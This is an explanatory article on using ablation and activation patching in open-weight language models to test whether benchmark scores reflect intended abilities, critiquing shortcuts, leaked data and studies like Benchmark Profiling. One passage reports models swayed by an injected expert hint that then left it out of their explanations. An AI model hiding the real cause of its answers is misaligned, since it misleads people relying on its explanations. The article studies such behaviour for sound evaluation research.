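# Causal interventions on model components as tests of what capability benchmarks measure

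## Benchmark scores, shortcuts and interventions inside a model

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as mathematics problems or legal questions. Researchers treat an AI model's score on it as a measure of some ability. Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so a high score does not show how the model reached its answers. The model may have worked the problems out, as the benchmark's makers intended. It may also have recalled leaked answers from its training data, or used a cue in the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer.

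Causal interventions on model components are one way to tell these cases apart. Researchers disable or replace part of the network, run the model on the same items again and measure how the answers change. Damaging the parts that add and multiply should lower an arithmetic score much more if the model calculates its answers than if it recalls them. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It requires access to a model's internal values, so the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most of those models are small.

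### What a score measures

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarks to psychological tests, with the model as the test taker. In their account, a benchmark consists of a problem to solve, a standard dataset, a metric and a public ranking. The metric assigns each item an error based on how far the model's answer is from the reference answer, and the score is the average error over all items. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a model that gets 820 of 1,000 items right has an average error of 0.18, or an accuracy of 82%.

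A benchmark score alone supports only a claim about how the model would do on further items of the same kind. It supports even that claim only if nobody used the test items to build the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Leaked test items break the first condition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can be enough to inflate a score.

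A claim about an ability goes further than a claim about a score, because an ability such as reasoning is a construct, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric to show where the link between score and ability can fail. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Anyone who treats a GSM8K score as a measure of that reasoning assumes that a model cannot match the answers without it.

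Benchmark makers often don't defend such assumptions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The usual statistical evidence is that scores correlate more strongly with scores on tests of similar abilities than with scores on tests of different ones. That helps, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks can also correlate because the same shortcut works on both.

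### Right answers by other routes

A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the computation that the benchmark's makers meant to test. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from its questioners. Early language benchmarks had the same problem. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that on popular datasets for this task, models could often give the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences.

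Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues of this sort in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models. They trained a simple statistical classifier, logistic regression, to predict the correct answer from counts of single words and two-word sequences in the question, or from general measures of how readable the text was. Such a classifier has no grasp of law or of spatial relations, so a system could get the items it predicts right without the ability under test. They scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

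kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

A classifier that gets 80% on a two-choice benchmark, where guessing gets 50%, has a kappa of 0.6, while guessing has a kappa of 0. The best classifier had a kappa above 0.2, the level that Pacchiardi and colleagues took as small but detectable agreement, on nine of the nineteen benchmarks. Its kappa was above 0.6 on a legal benchmark about corporate lobbying and on SpaceNLI, a test of spatial inference.

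A cue in the data does not prove that any language model uses it, so Pacchiardi and colleagues split the test items by whether the classifier had predicted them correctly and compared how 44 language models did on the two groups. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items. But those items might be easier, in which case a model with the real ability would also do better on them. The researchers call their evidence on this point inconclusive.

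Withholding part of each item gives similarly ambiguous results. A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have spotted the odd one out, or it may have guessed the question from the options and answered it, which is close to what the test is meant to measure. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore counts an item as open to shortcuts only when models solve it from the options alone and the question they guess does not match the real one. Listed options can also let a model choose the right answer after a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares the same problems with and without listed options, and describes models that compute a wrong value and then select the option nearest to it.

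The most detailed recent measurements, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026), cover free answers to science problems. The researchers studied correct answers that models reach by searching, guessing, or proposing an answer and then checking that it fits. They count a solution as a shortcut when such a step replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Trying candidate roots is not a shortcut where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every case. Recalling a plausible answer and checking it against one condition is a shortcut if other candidates would also meet that condition.

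One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root of the product, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the matching sequence must be correct, and many mathematicians would accept the solution. Ren and colleagues classify it as a shortcut because the search replaces the number-theoretic derivation they think the problem is meant to test. Their rates therefore depend on judgements about what each problem is meant to test.

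The main corpus contains 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and did not mention shortcuts. Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote, and none judged its own. The judges received the problem and the solution but no reference answer. To calibrate them, the researchers had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions, 180 for tuning the judges' instructions and 120 for a final test.

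The share of solutions that the judges flagged rose with difficulty:

| Problems | All models tested | Strongest version of each model family | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written frontier questions) | 37.4% | 26.3% | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% |

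Only the leading models were tested on the textbook problems, so the column for the strongest versions compares difficulty levels more fairly. These shares include solutions with wrong answers. Among answers that received credit, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

Ren and colleagues present all their rates as lower bounds, because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. At those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if shortcuts make up more than about 30% of solutions. The higher figures are therefore lower bounds, but a low figure such as the 8.2% could as easily be too high as too low. The judges flagged almost no solutions to textbook problems, which suggests that false alarms are rarer where the work is routine.

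A further experiment tested whether three strong models could do the intended reasoning on problems where they took shortcuts. The researchers added instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the models decline to answer. As the instructions grew stricter, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while refusals rose from zero to 22.5%. The share of answers both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the properly derived share from 51.9% to 56.2%, which shows that the models had sometimes skipped reasoning they could do. A model's use of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the intended ability.

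The judges in this study read written solutions, which may not match the computation that produced the answers. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point about displayed reasoning in general. A model could recall an answer and write a flawless derivation of it. Researchers have to examine the network itself to detect this.

### The parts of a transformer

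Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it assigns weights that sum to one to that token and all earlier ones, then uses them to mix information from those positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the last word can bring in information that earlier layers gathered at "Tower". An MLP layer works on one token position at a time. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. Barez and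 colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP layers as transforming it and often supplying stored facts.

Neither kind of part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling between steps, the stream after any layer is:

running sum = token's initial numbers + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

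After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a raw score called a logit for every token it could produce next. Tokens with higher logits are more likely. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing answer, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome".

A component is any part of a model that researchers can change on its own, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a set of weights. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. The additive design makes interventions easy, since a researcher can swap one term of the sum for another. But every later component receives the altered sum, so changing one head affects the answer both directly, through its own term, and indirectly, through the later components.

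### Ablation

To ablate a component is to disable it and run the model again. Researchers can do so by setting its weights to zero, or by replacing its activation while the model runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish several replacements:

- In zero ablation, the replacement is zero.
- In mean ablation, it is the component's average activation over a dataset.
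- In resample ablation, it is the component's activation from a run on a different input.

Suppose that one number in a head's output is always between 10.0 and 10.4, and that only the variation carries information about the question. Zero ablation removes this information, but it also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers depend on, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the question. Mean ablation replaces the number with 10.2 on every item, which removes only the variation. Resample ablation inserts a value that the head produced on another item, say 10.4, so later layers receive a normal value with the wrong information. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they generally prefer replacements from real runs. Later comparisons of methods show that the choice of ablation can change the result of an experiment.

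### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run, and then measures the change in the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. The right answer is "Paris".
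2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched model now favours "Paris", that component's activation was enough to restore the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching in this direction denoising. Noising does the reverse, starting from the Eiffel Tower prompt and overwriting one activation with its value from the Colosseum run. If the model then stops favouring "Paris", the clean activation was necessary for that answer. Noising is also called resample ablation.

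Corrupting a component in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give different results. If an answer requires two components, A and B, to work together, corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does no harm. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore overlook components that matter.

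What a patch can reveal also depends on the pair of prompts. The two prompts above differ only in the landmark, so patching between them finds components that handle the landmark but not those that handle English grammar. Patching between an English and an Italian prompt about the Colosseum would find components that track the language. In work on benchmarks, the two inputs therefore have to differ in the information that the intended computation uses.

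Researchers usually report the effect as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Say that the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, where the model prefers "Rome". After the researcher restores one component, it is 2.0. Then:

recovery = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

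The restored activation closed three quarters of the gap, which gives a value of 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the clean result. The value falls below 0 if a patch pushes the answer further from the clean result, and rises above 1 if it overshoots. A restored activation late in the network already contains the effects of clean activations in earlier layers, so the fractions for different components can add up to more than 1, and 0.75 should not be read as this component's share of the total effect.

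Benchmark accuracy would be a cruder measure of the same patch's effect. A logit difference of 2.0 puts "Paris" ahead of "Rome", so if no other token scores higher, the item changes from wrong to right, just as it would with full recovery. A patch that moved the difference from −1.0 to −0.1 would close more than a fifth of the gap without changing accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference for this reason when they search for components, though they accept accuracy for a final check because people often care about whether the model gets the question right.

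Lee and colleagues observe that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle rules of thumb. Both would get the same benchmark score, but interventions offer a way to distinguish them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an ablation or a patch can establish that a component matters to a behaviour without establishing what the component does. A drop in a benchmark score after ablation therefore bears on construct validity only if there are separate grounds for linking the ablated components to the ability under test. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) is one attempt to use ablation in this way across whole benchmarks. In that study and the others, the evidence has to show whether the score depends on the components that carry out the intended computation.

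## What an intervention would have to show

Suppose that disabling a model's arithmetic components lowers its score on a mathematics benchmark. Anyone who concludes that the benchmark measures arithmetic is relying on an argument like this:

1. In this model, the components C carry out the ability X.
2. Disabling C lowers the model's score on benchmark B.
3. Therefore B measures X.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because C might also do something else that B requires, or disabling C might damage the whole model. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat every claim about a benchmark's validity as an argument in which a measurement and a set of assumptions together imply a conclusion, so one failed assumption can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each one,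 and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

An ablation experiment can show at most that this model's score on benchmark B depends on ability X. Another model might reach the same score by a shortcut. B might also test only a small part of X. For example, a model's score on a set of one-digit sums could depend entirely on its arithmetic components, and the set would still be a poor test of arithmetic. Ablation provides no evidence about how well a test covers the important aspects of an ability, which Bean and colleagues call content validity.

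Ablation is more directly relevant to what Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account of validity, which requires a causal relationship between the ability and the score. Disabling an ability and measuring the score tests that relationship, provided the researcher has found the right components and the intervention leaves everything else intact.

### Other reasons for a lower score

The researcher may have picked the wrong components. Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish word for "the". If every doctor in the example sentences is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron's activity fits "doctor" and "male" equally well. Finding out which it tracks requires sentences with female doctors or men who aren't doctors. Supposed arithmetic components could likewise respond to digits, or to any question that asks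 for a number.

Choosing the components C by their effect on the benchmark B would make the argument circular. If C is the set whose removal lowers the score on B the most, the drop was certain in advance and is not evidence about the capability X. C has to be chosen using other tasks, such as plain sums.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on its own, but this test can favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared candidate circuits of equal size and found that the more faithful one sometimes did substantially worse on new items. The ranking also changed with the values that the experimenters substituted for the rest of the network.

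A score can also fall because the intervention damaged the model in general. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes damaging attention or MLP layers and checking the models' responses for clinical symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention damage and 59.4% after MLP damage. MLP damage led to vague or formulaic answers that drifted from the prompt, while attention damage mostly harmed fluency, and either problem would lower scores on nearly any benchmark.

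Correcting for the severity of damage is difficult. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared how ablations affected a model's comprehension and word production, and measured severity by how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The researchers later withdrew two of their summary statistics because the first depended on the scales of the two scores and the second was explained by a term that both scores shared.

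The disabled components may handle only the answer format. In a multiple-choice test, some components may convert the chosen option into its letter. Disabling them would lower scores on law, history and arithmetic alike, even though the model could still work out the answers. Disabling the same number of random components would not reveal the problem, because a random set would probably miss the ones that handle letters. Testing the model on another subject in the same format would reveal it, as would asking the original questions without listed options.

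### The pattern that would support the conclusion

These alternatives determine what a researcher has to show. Disabling C should lower the score on B (necessity). Restoring C's activations in a corrupted run should bring back the right answers (sufficiency). Disabling C should also lower the score on B more than it lowers scores on tests of other abilities, and more than an equally large intervention elsewhere in the model does (specificity).

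The invented scores below illustrate necessity and specificity. Both benchmarks offer four options per question, so guessing gets 25%.

| Components disabled | Arithmetic benchmark (B) | Reading benchmark (B′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| Arithmetic components (C) | 35% | 72% |
| Reading components (C′) | 76% | 40% |
| Random components, same number | 77% | 73% |

Disabling the arithmetic components removes 45 of the 55 points by which the model beat guessing on B. It lowers the score on the reading benchmark by only 3 points, about as much as disabling random components does, so the model can still follow a question and pick a letter. General damage or a problem with the format is therefore unlikely to explain the drop on B.

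The table includes a row for the reading components because the arithmetic benchmark might be more fragile in general. If disabling the reading components had cut the arithmetic score to 45% and the reading score only to 70%, arithmetic would have fallen more under both interventions, and its sensitivity to C would mean little. In the table, each intervention mainly lowers the score on a different benchmark, which a difference in fragility alone cannot explain.

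Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. Benchmarks will rarely separate this cleanly, because a mathematics word problem, for example, also requires reading. The most useful comparison benchmark requires everything that B requires except the ability under test.

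The table leaves out sufficiency, which has to be tested by patching. For example, a model could be given one problem about three boxes of four pens and another about three boxes of five. If copying C's activations from the four-pen run into the five-pen run changes the answer from 15 to 12, C carries information about the calculation. A component that only keeps activations at a normal size could be necessary for both answers, but copying its activations between the runs would not change one answer into the other.

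The traditional reading of double dissociation in neuropsychology assumes that the mind consists of separate modules, which many researchers dispute. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long literature showing that networks without separable modules can also produce double dissociations.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated a related problem on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and tested whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

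Some transistors stopped only one game when removed, although they do generic work such as adding binary digits. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a perfect double dissociation, but it would be naive to conclude that either is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation.

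A double dissociation between two benchmarks shows that the scores depend on different parts of the model, but it doesn't show what those parts do. Evidence of their function has to come from simpler tasks that each isolate one operation.

### A control for the selection procedure

Random components are a weak control because a selection procedure tends to pick influential components of any kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes running the same procedure with the identity of the variable under test removed, and counting only the effect that exceeds this stronger control.

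specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control intervention

Eftekharizadeh studied whether models' explanations of their answers draw on the real cause of those answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the claim raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Asked afterwards why they had chosen it, the models almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the computation behind the explanation still used the claim.

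In one model, a direction in the activations predicted, with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is perfect), which option the expert had named. Intervening along that direction had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with similar geometry in all three repetitions. Most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had named, although most researchers would have counted the result as a success. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for the named option and fitted another direction by the same procedure, and that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

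The equivalent control for a benchmark would be to shuffle the labels that mark tasks as arithmetic or non-arithmetic, rerun the search for components, and disable the components it finds. In the invented example, disabling C lowered the arithmetic benchmark score by 45 points, and disabling random components lowered it by 3. If disabling the components from the shuffled search lowered it by 30, the effect specific to arithmetic would be 15 points instead of 42.

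A study also needs to check that its real and control interventions change the model's activations by similar amounts. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the two interventions had changed its activations by different amounts, which could explain the result. Ablating equal numbers of components has the same weakness, since some components contribute far more to the running sum than others.

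If a control fails, the claim that the model uses the variable is, in Eftekharizadeh's terms, "not established". The claim could still be true, because the model might use the variable through components or activation patterns that the experiment did not test.

### Can interventions serve as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation can itself be a form of evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The claim that a score depends on certain arithmetic components can be falsified, because ablating those components might leave the score unchanged. To meet the other two standards, the result would have to recur on new items and predict which unfamiliar problems the model will get wrong. Lee and colleagues rated four families of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probing, and found that none currently meets all three standards.

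Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. Kalaitzidis applies this standard to a proposal for testing autonomous learning by counting how many trials a system needs to learn a task. A system that learns from live feedback and one that relies on its earlier training could need the same number, so Kalaitzidis suggests disrupting the feedback to see whether learning suffers. The paper is a conceptual audit and includes no experiment showing that such tests work better than ordinary benchmarks.

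Ablation can supply half of what Kalaitzidis asks for. A model with its arithmetic components disabled lacks the target mechanism, if the researcher has found all of them. If it still scores well, the benchmark has failed to test for that mechanism. A collapse in its score shows only that this damaged model didn't find another way to pass. A model trained differently might still pass by recalling leaked answers.

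Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual experiments support the causal claims researchers make from them. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that a successful patch shows only that changing some components is sufficient to change the output on average, not that the model needs those components or that no others could have the same effect. This matters for benchmarks because a model might have memorised an answer and also be able to calculate it. Restoring the arithmetic components in a corrupted run could then bring back the right answer, even though the model would get the original item right without them.

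Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend patching in both directions. They add that saying a component is necessary for a particular item is a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. This matters less for a benchmark score, which is an average, because researchers can measure the average effect of an ablation directly. Even so, backup components can hide a component's importance by taking over when it fails.

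Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for each claim. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the conditions under which an experiment would single out one causal explanation. For patching, they list three: the chosen components include every relevant pathway, the patch does not activate normally dormant pathways, and the metric reflects the property of interest. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) is about violations of the second condition, in which a patch produces the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. In a benchmark study,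 the third condition is the assumption that a lower score reflects a loss of the ability.

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a section on the assumptions behind their causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect as causal support without separating it from the assumptions. Three more did the same but with caveats. The other two, both critiques of methods, kept the measure and the assumptions separate.

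A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section, but this adds little evidence because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Under a strict rule, they judged that 19 papers substituted a measure for the assumptions, and the number rose to 26 under a permissive rule. The coders often disagreed on this question (kappa = 0.43). Lin and Liu also picked the papers in the main audit by hand. The audits show that well-known papers leave these assumptions out, but not how common the omission is across the field.

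### Changing the test items instead

Changing the questions is an easier way to look for shortcuts, and it also works on closed models. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which controlled changes to GSM8K-style problems could lower high scores. A model should still solve most of the changed problems if it worked out the original answers, but not if it had memorised them.

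One kind of change is rarely enough, however. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, analyse models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in view. The correct speed is proportional to three inputs: the distance in pixels, the real length that the ruler assigns to each pixel, and the frame rate given in the prompt. If a model's answer varies with each input raised to a fixed power θ, then

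log(new answer / old answer) = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

where each a is the factor by which the experimenter multiplies an input. A correct method has all three powers equal to 1, and a power of 0 means that the model ignores the input. The formula gives these ratios of new to old answers:

| Model's method | Ruler labels doubled | Whole picture enlarged twofold | Stated frame rate doubled |
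|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the ruler labels cannot distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores the entire video. Quadrupling the labels would not distinguish them either, but enlarging the picture would. In general, a test of n inputs needs at least n independent changes. The proof covers only models whose answers follow the formula, but ablation has a similar limit, because disabling more of the arithmetic components cannot show whether the damage is specific to arithmetic.

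Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated that a model could get a third of the items right without looking at the ruler, by always naming the same one of three equally common ruler scales. The three vision-language models they tested scored close to zero, because they defaulted to round numbers that matched none of the scales. The experiment could not distinguish any of them from the same model told to ignore the video.

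Changing a benchmark item shows which inputs affect a model's answer, but different computations can respond to the same change in the same way. The model that found six consecutive primes by searching near the sixth root of their product would also succeed with a different product, which would suggest that it had a sound general method. An intervention could show that the model does not use the number-theoretic reasoning the problem was meant to test, if anyone could locate the components that carry out that reasoning.

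Rewording test problems and disabling model components can also lead to different conclusions when a model calculates correctly but misreads the new wording. Its score would fall on the reworded problems, although disabling its arithmetic components would show that it does calculate.

*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) accepts that work on a model's internals can support strong causal claims, but doubts that the findings translate easily into descriptions of behaviour across tasks. It recommends using behavioural tests to find a pattern and then interventions to investigate how the model produces it.

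In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) combined the two methods in a small experiment. They trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for column names, and the correct names appeared in the schema, a description of the database. Only one copy saw the schema during training. The other still got 93.5% of table and column names right on the test set, compared with 99.1% for the copy that had the schema.

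The researchers then changed one word of the schema in 100 prompts. An item passed if the change shifted the model's preference between two answers by more than a set amount, if restoring that word's original activation in a single layer recovered at least 90% of the shift, and if the same layer worked across items. In the copy trained with the schema, 76% of items passed, compared with 59% in the copy trained without it, although the second copy had never learned to use a schema.

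Such a high pass rate makes the check hard to interpret for a single model. The original and altered prompts differed in only one word, so restoring that word's activation in an early layer nearly restores the original prompt. The check may therefore have tested little more than whether the word had any influence.

Withholding the schema separated the two copies more clearly. Without it, the copy trained with schemas got 40.4% of names right, compared with 93.5% for the copy trained without them. But an unfamiliar prompt can also reduce performance more generally. When the researchers added the schema to the prompts of the copy trained without it, the share of completely correct queries fell from 72.1% to 10.4%.

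## Disabling the parts tied to an ability and re-running the benchmark

The most direct way to test what an existing benchmark measures is to find the parts of a model that serve some ability, disable them and run the benchmark again. In *Benchmark Profiling*, researchers at two Korean universities did this for ten abilities and ten well-known benchmarks, using three open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Other groups have chosen which parts to disable by comparing activations on two kinds of text, a method taken from brain imaging. They have mostly studied mathematics and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel.

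### Ten abilities and ten damaged models

The ten abilities follow a standard psychological classification, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The others are contextual recall (finding a detail in the prompt), long-term knowledge (recalling a fact from training) and understanding semantic relationships, such as who manages whom in a company.

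For each ability, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini model write 2,000 questions with four options each. A typical quantitative question is a word problem with three to five numbers, at least one of them irrelevant, and its wrong options match common student mistakes. The researchers then repeated the same procedure for every ability:

1. They trained the model briefly on the questions for that ability. They needed this step only to measure gradients, and discarded the trained copy.
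2. They gave each weight in the MLP layers an importance score.
3. In the original model, they set the 1.024% of MLP weights with the highest scores to zero.
4. They ran the original and the damaged model on all ten benchmarks.

The importance score is:

importance = |gradient of the loss × weight|

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full value, so multiplying the weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01. Because importance is an absolute value, a weight whose removal would improve the answers can rank as high as one whose removal would harm them. The estimate also covers only one weight at a time, while the experiment removes tens of millions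 together.

The researchers tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose 1.024% as the smallest that gave a clear effect specific to each ability. Choosing the share this way can make the results look more specific than they would with a share fixed in advance.

They zeroed only MLP weights because zeroing attention weights as well cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 77% to about 10% and made it fill its answers with repeated sums. With the attention weights intact, the damaged model still wrote fluently but made mistakes in its math. One problem asked how many minutes a woman walks in five days if she walks for five minutes in each of eight working hours a day. The original model answered 200, and the damaged one answered 12,000.

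### The Ability Impact Score

The researchers express each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

Ability Impact Score = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (baseline accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 1 means the ablation reduced accuracy to chance, and 0 means accuracy did not change. A negative score means the damaged model did better than the original. For benchmarks with free-form answers, chance accuracy is 0.

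The paper reports raw accuracies for two of the ablations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K and on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with short free-form answers. The scores below are calculated from them.

| Ablated ability | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K score | NQ-Open accuracy | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.30% | | 17.89% | |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.22% | 0.04 | 13.57% | 0.24 |
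| Contextual recall | 73.54% | 0.05 | 12.02% | 0.33 |

For quantitative reasoning on GSM8K, the calculation is (0.7730 − 0.7422) / (0.7730 − 0) = 0.0308 / 0.7730 = 0.04.

After the ablation, results fell by 3.1 percentage points on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, and by 4.3 on NQ-Open, the factual one. If the ablation had removed quantitative reasoning and little else, GSM8K should have fallen far more than NQ-Open. The gap between the scores is even wider, with 0.04 for GSM8K and 0.24 for NQ-Open, because the formula divides each loss by the baseline, which is much lower for NQ-Open.

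NQ-Open may be more fragile than GSM8K, since disabling contextual recall also lowered scores more on NQ-Open. Comparing the two ablations on the same benchmark avoids that problem, but it still doesn't support specificity, because disabling contextual recall did more harm than disabling quantitative reasoning on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, the difference was 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. These results don't show the double dissociation described earlier, in which each ablation mainly lowers the score on the benchmark for the ability it disables.

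The paper's main table lists different scores for the same ablations: 0.060 and 0.072 on GSM8K, and 0.070 and 0.088 on NQ-Open. These scores do not follow from the accuracies and the formula. The GSM8K scores are close to what the formula would give with a chance level of 25%, which would be right for questions with four options but not for free answers. A similar error does not explain the NQ-Open scores. Even by the published scores, disabling quantitative reasoning hurts performance on NQ-Open more than on GSM8K, and disabling contextual recall hurts performance on both benchmarks more than disabling quantitative reasoning does.

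### Do the profiles describe the benchmarks?

The researchers call the ten scores for a benchmark its profile. Here are some of the published scores for the same Llama model, next to the ability that each benchmark's name or purpose suggests:

| Benchmark | Expected ability | Its score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA (questions on logical passages) | Deductive | 0.019 | Temporal and commonsense, 0.033 each |
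| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive | 0.068 | Quantitative, 0.069 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | Inductive, 0.064 |
| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial, 0.094 |

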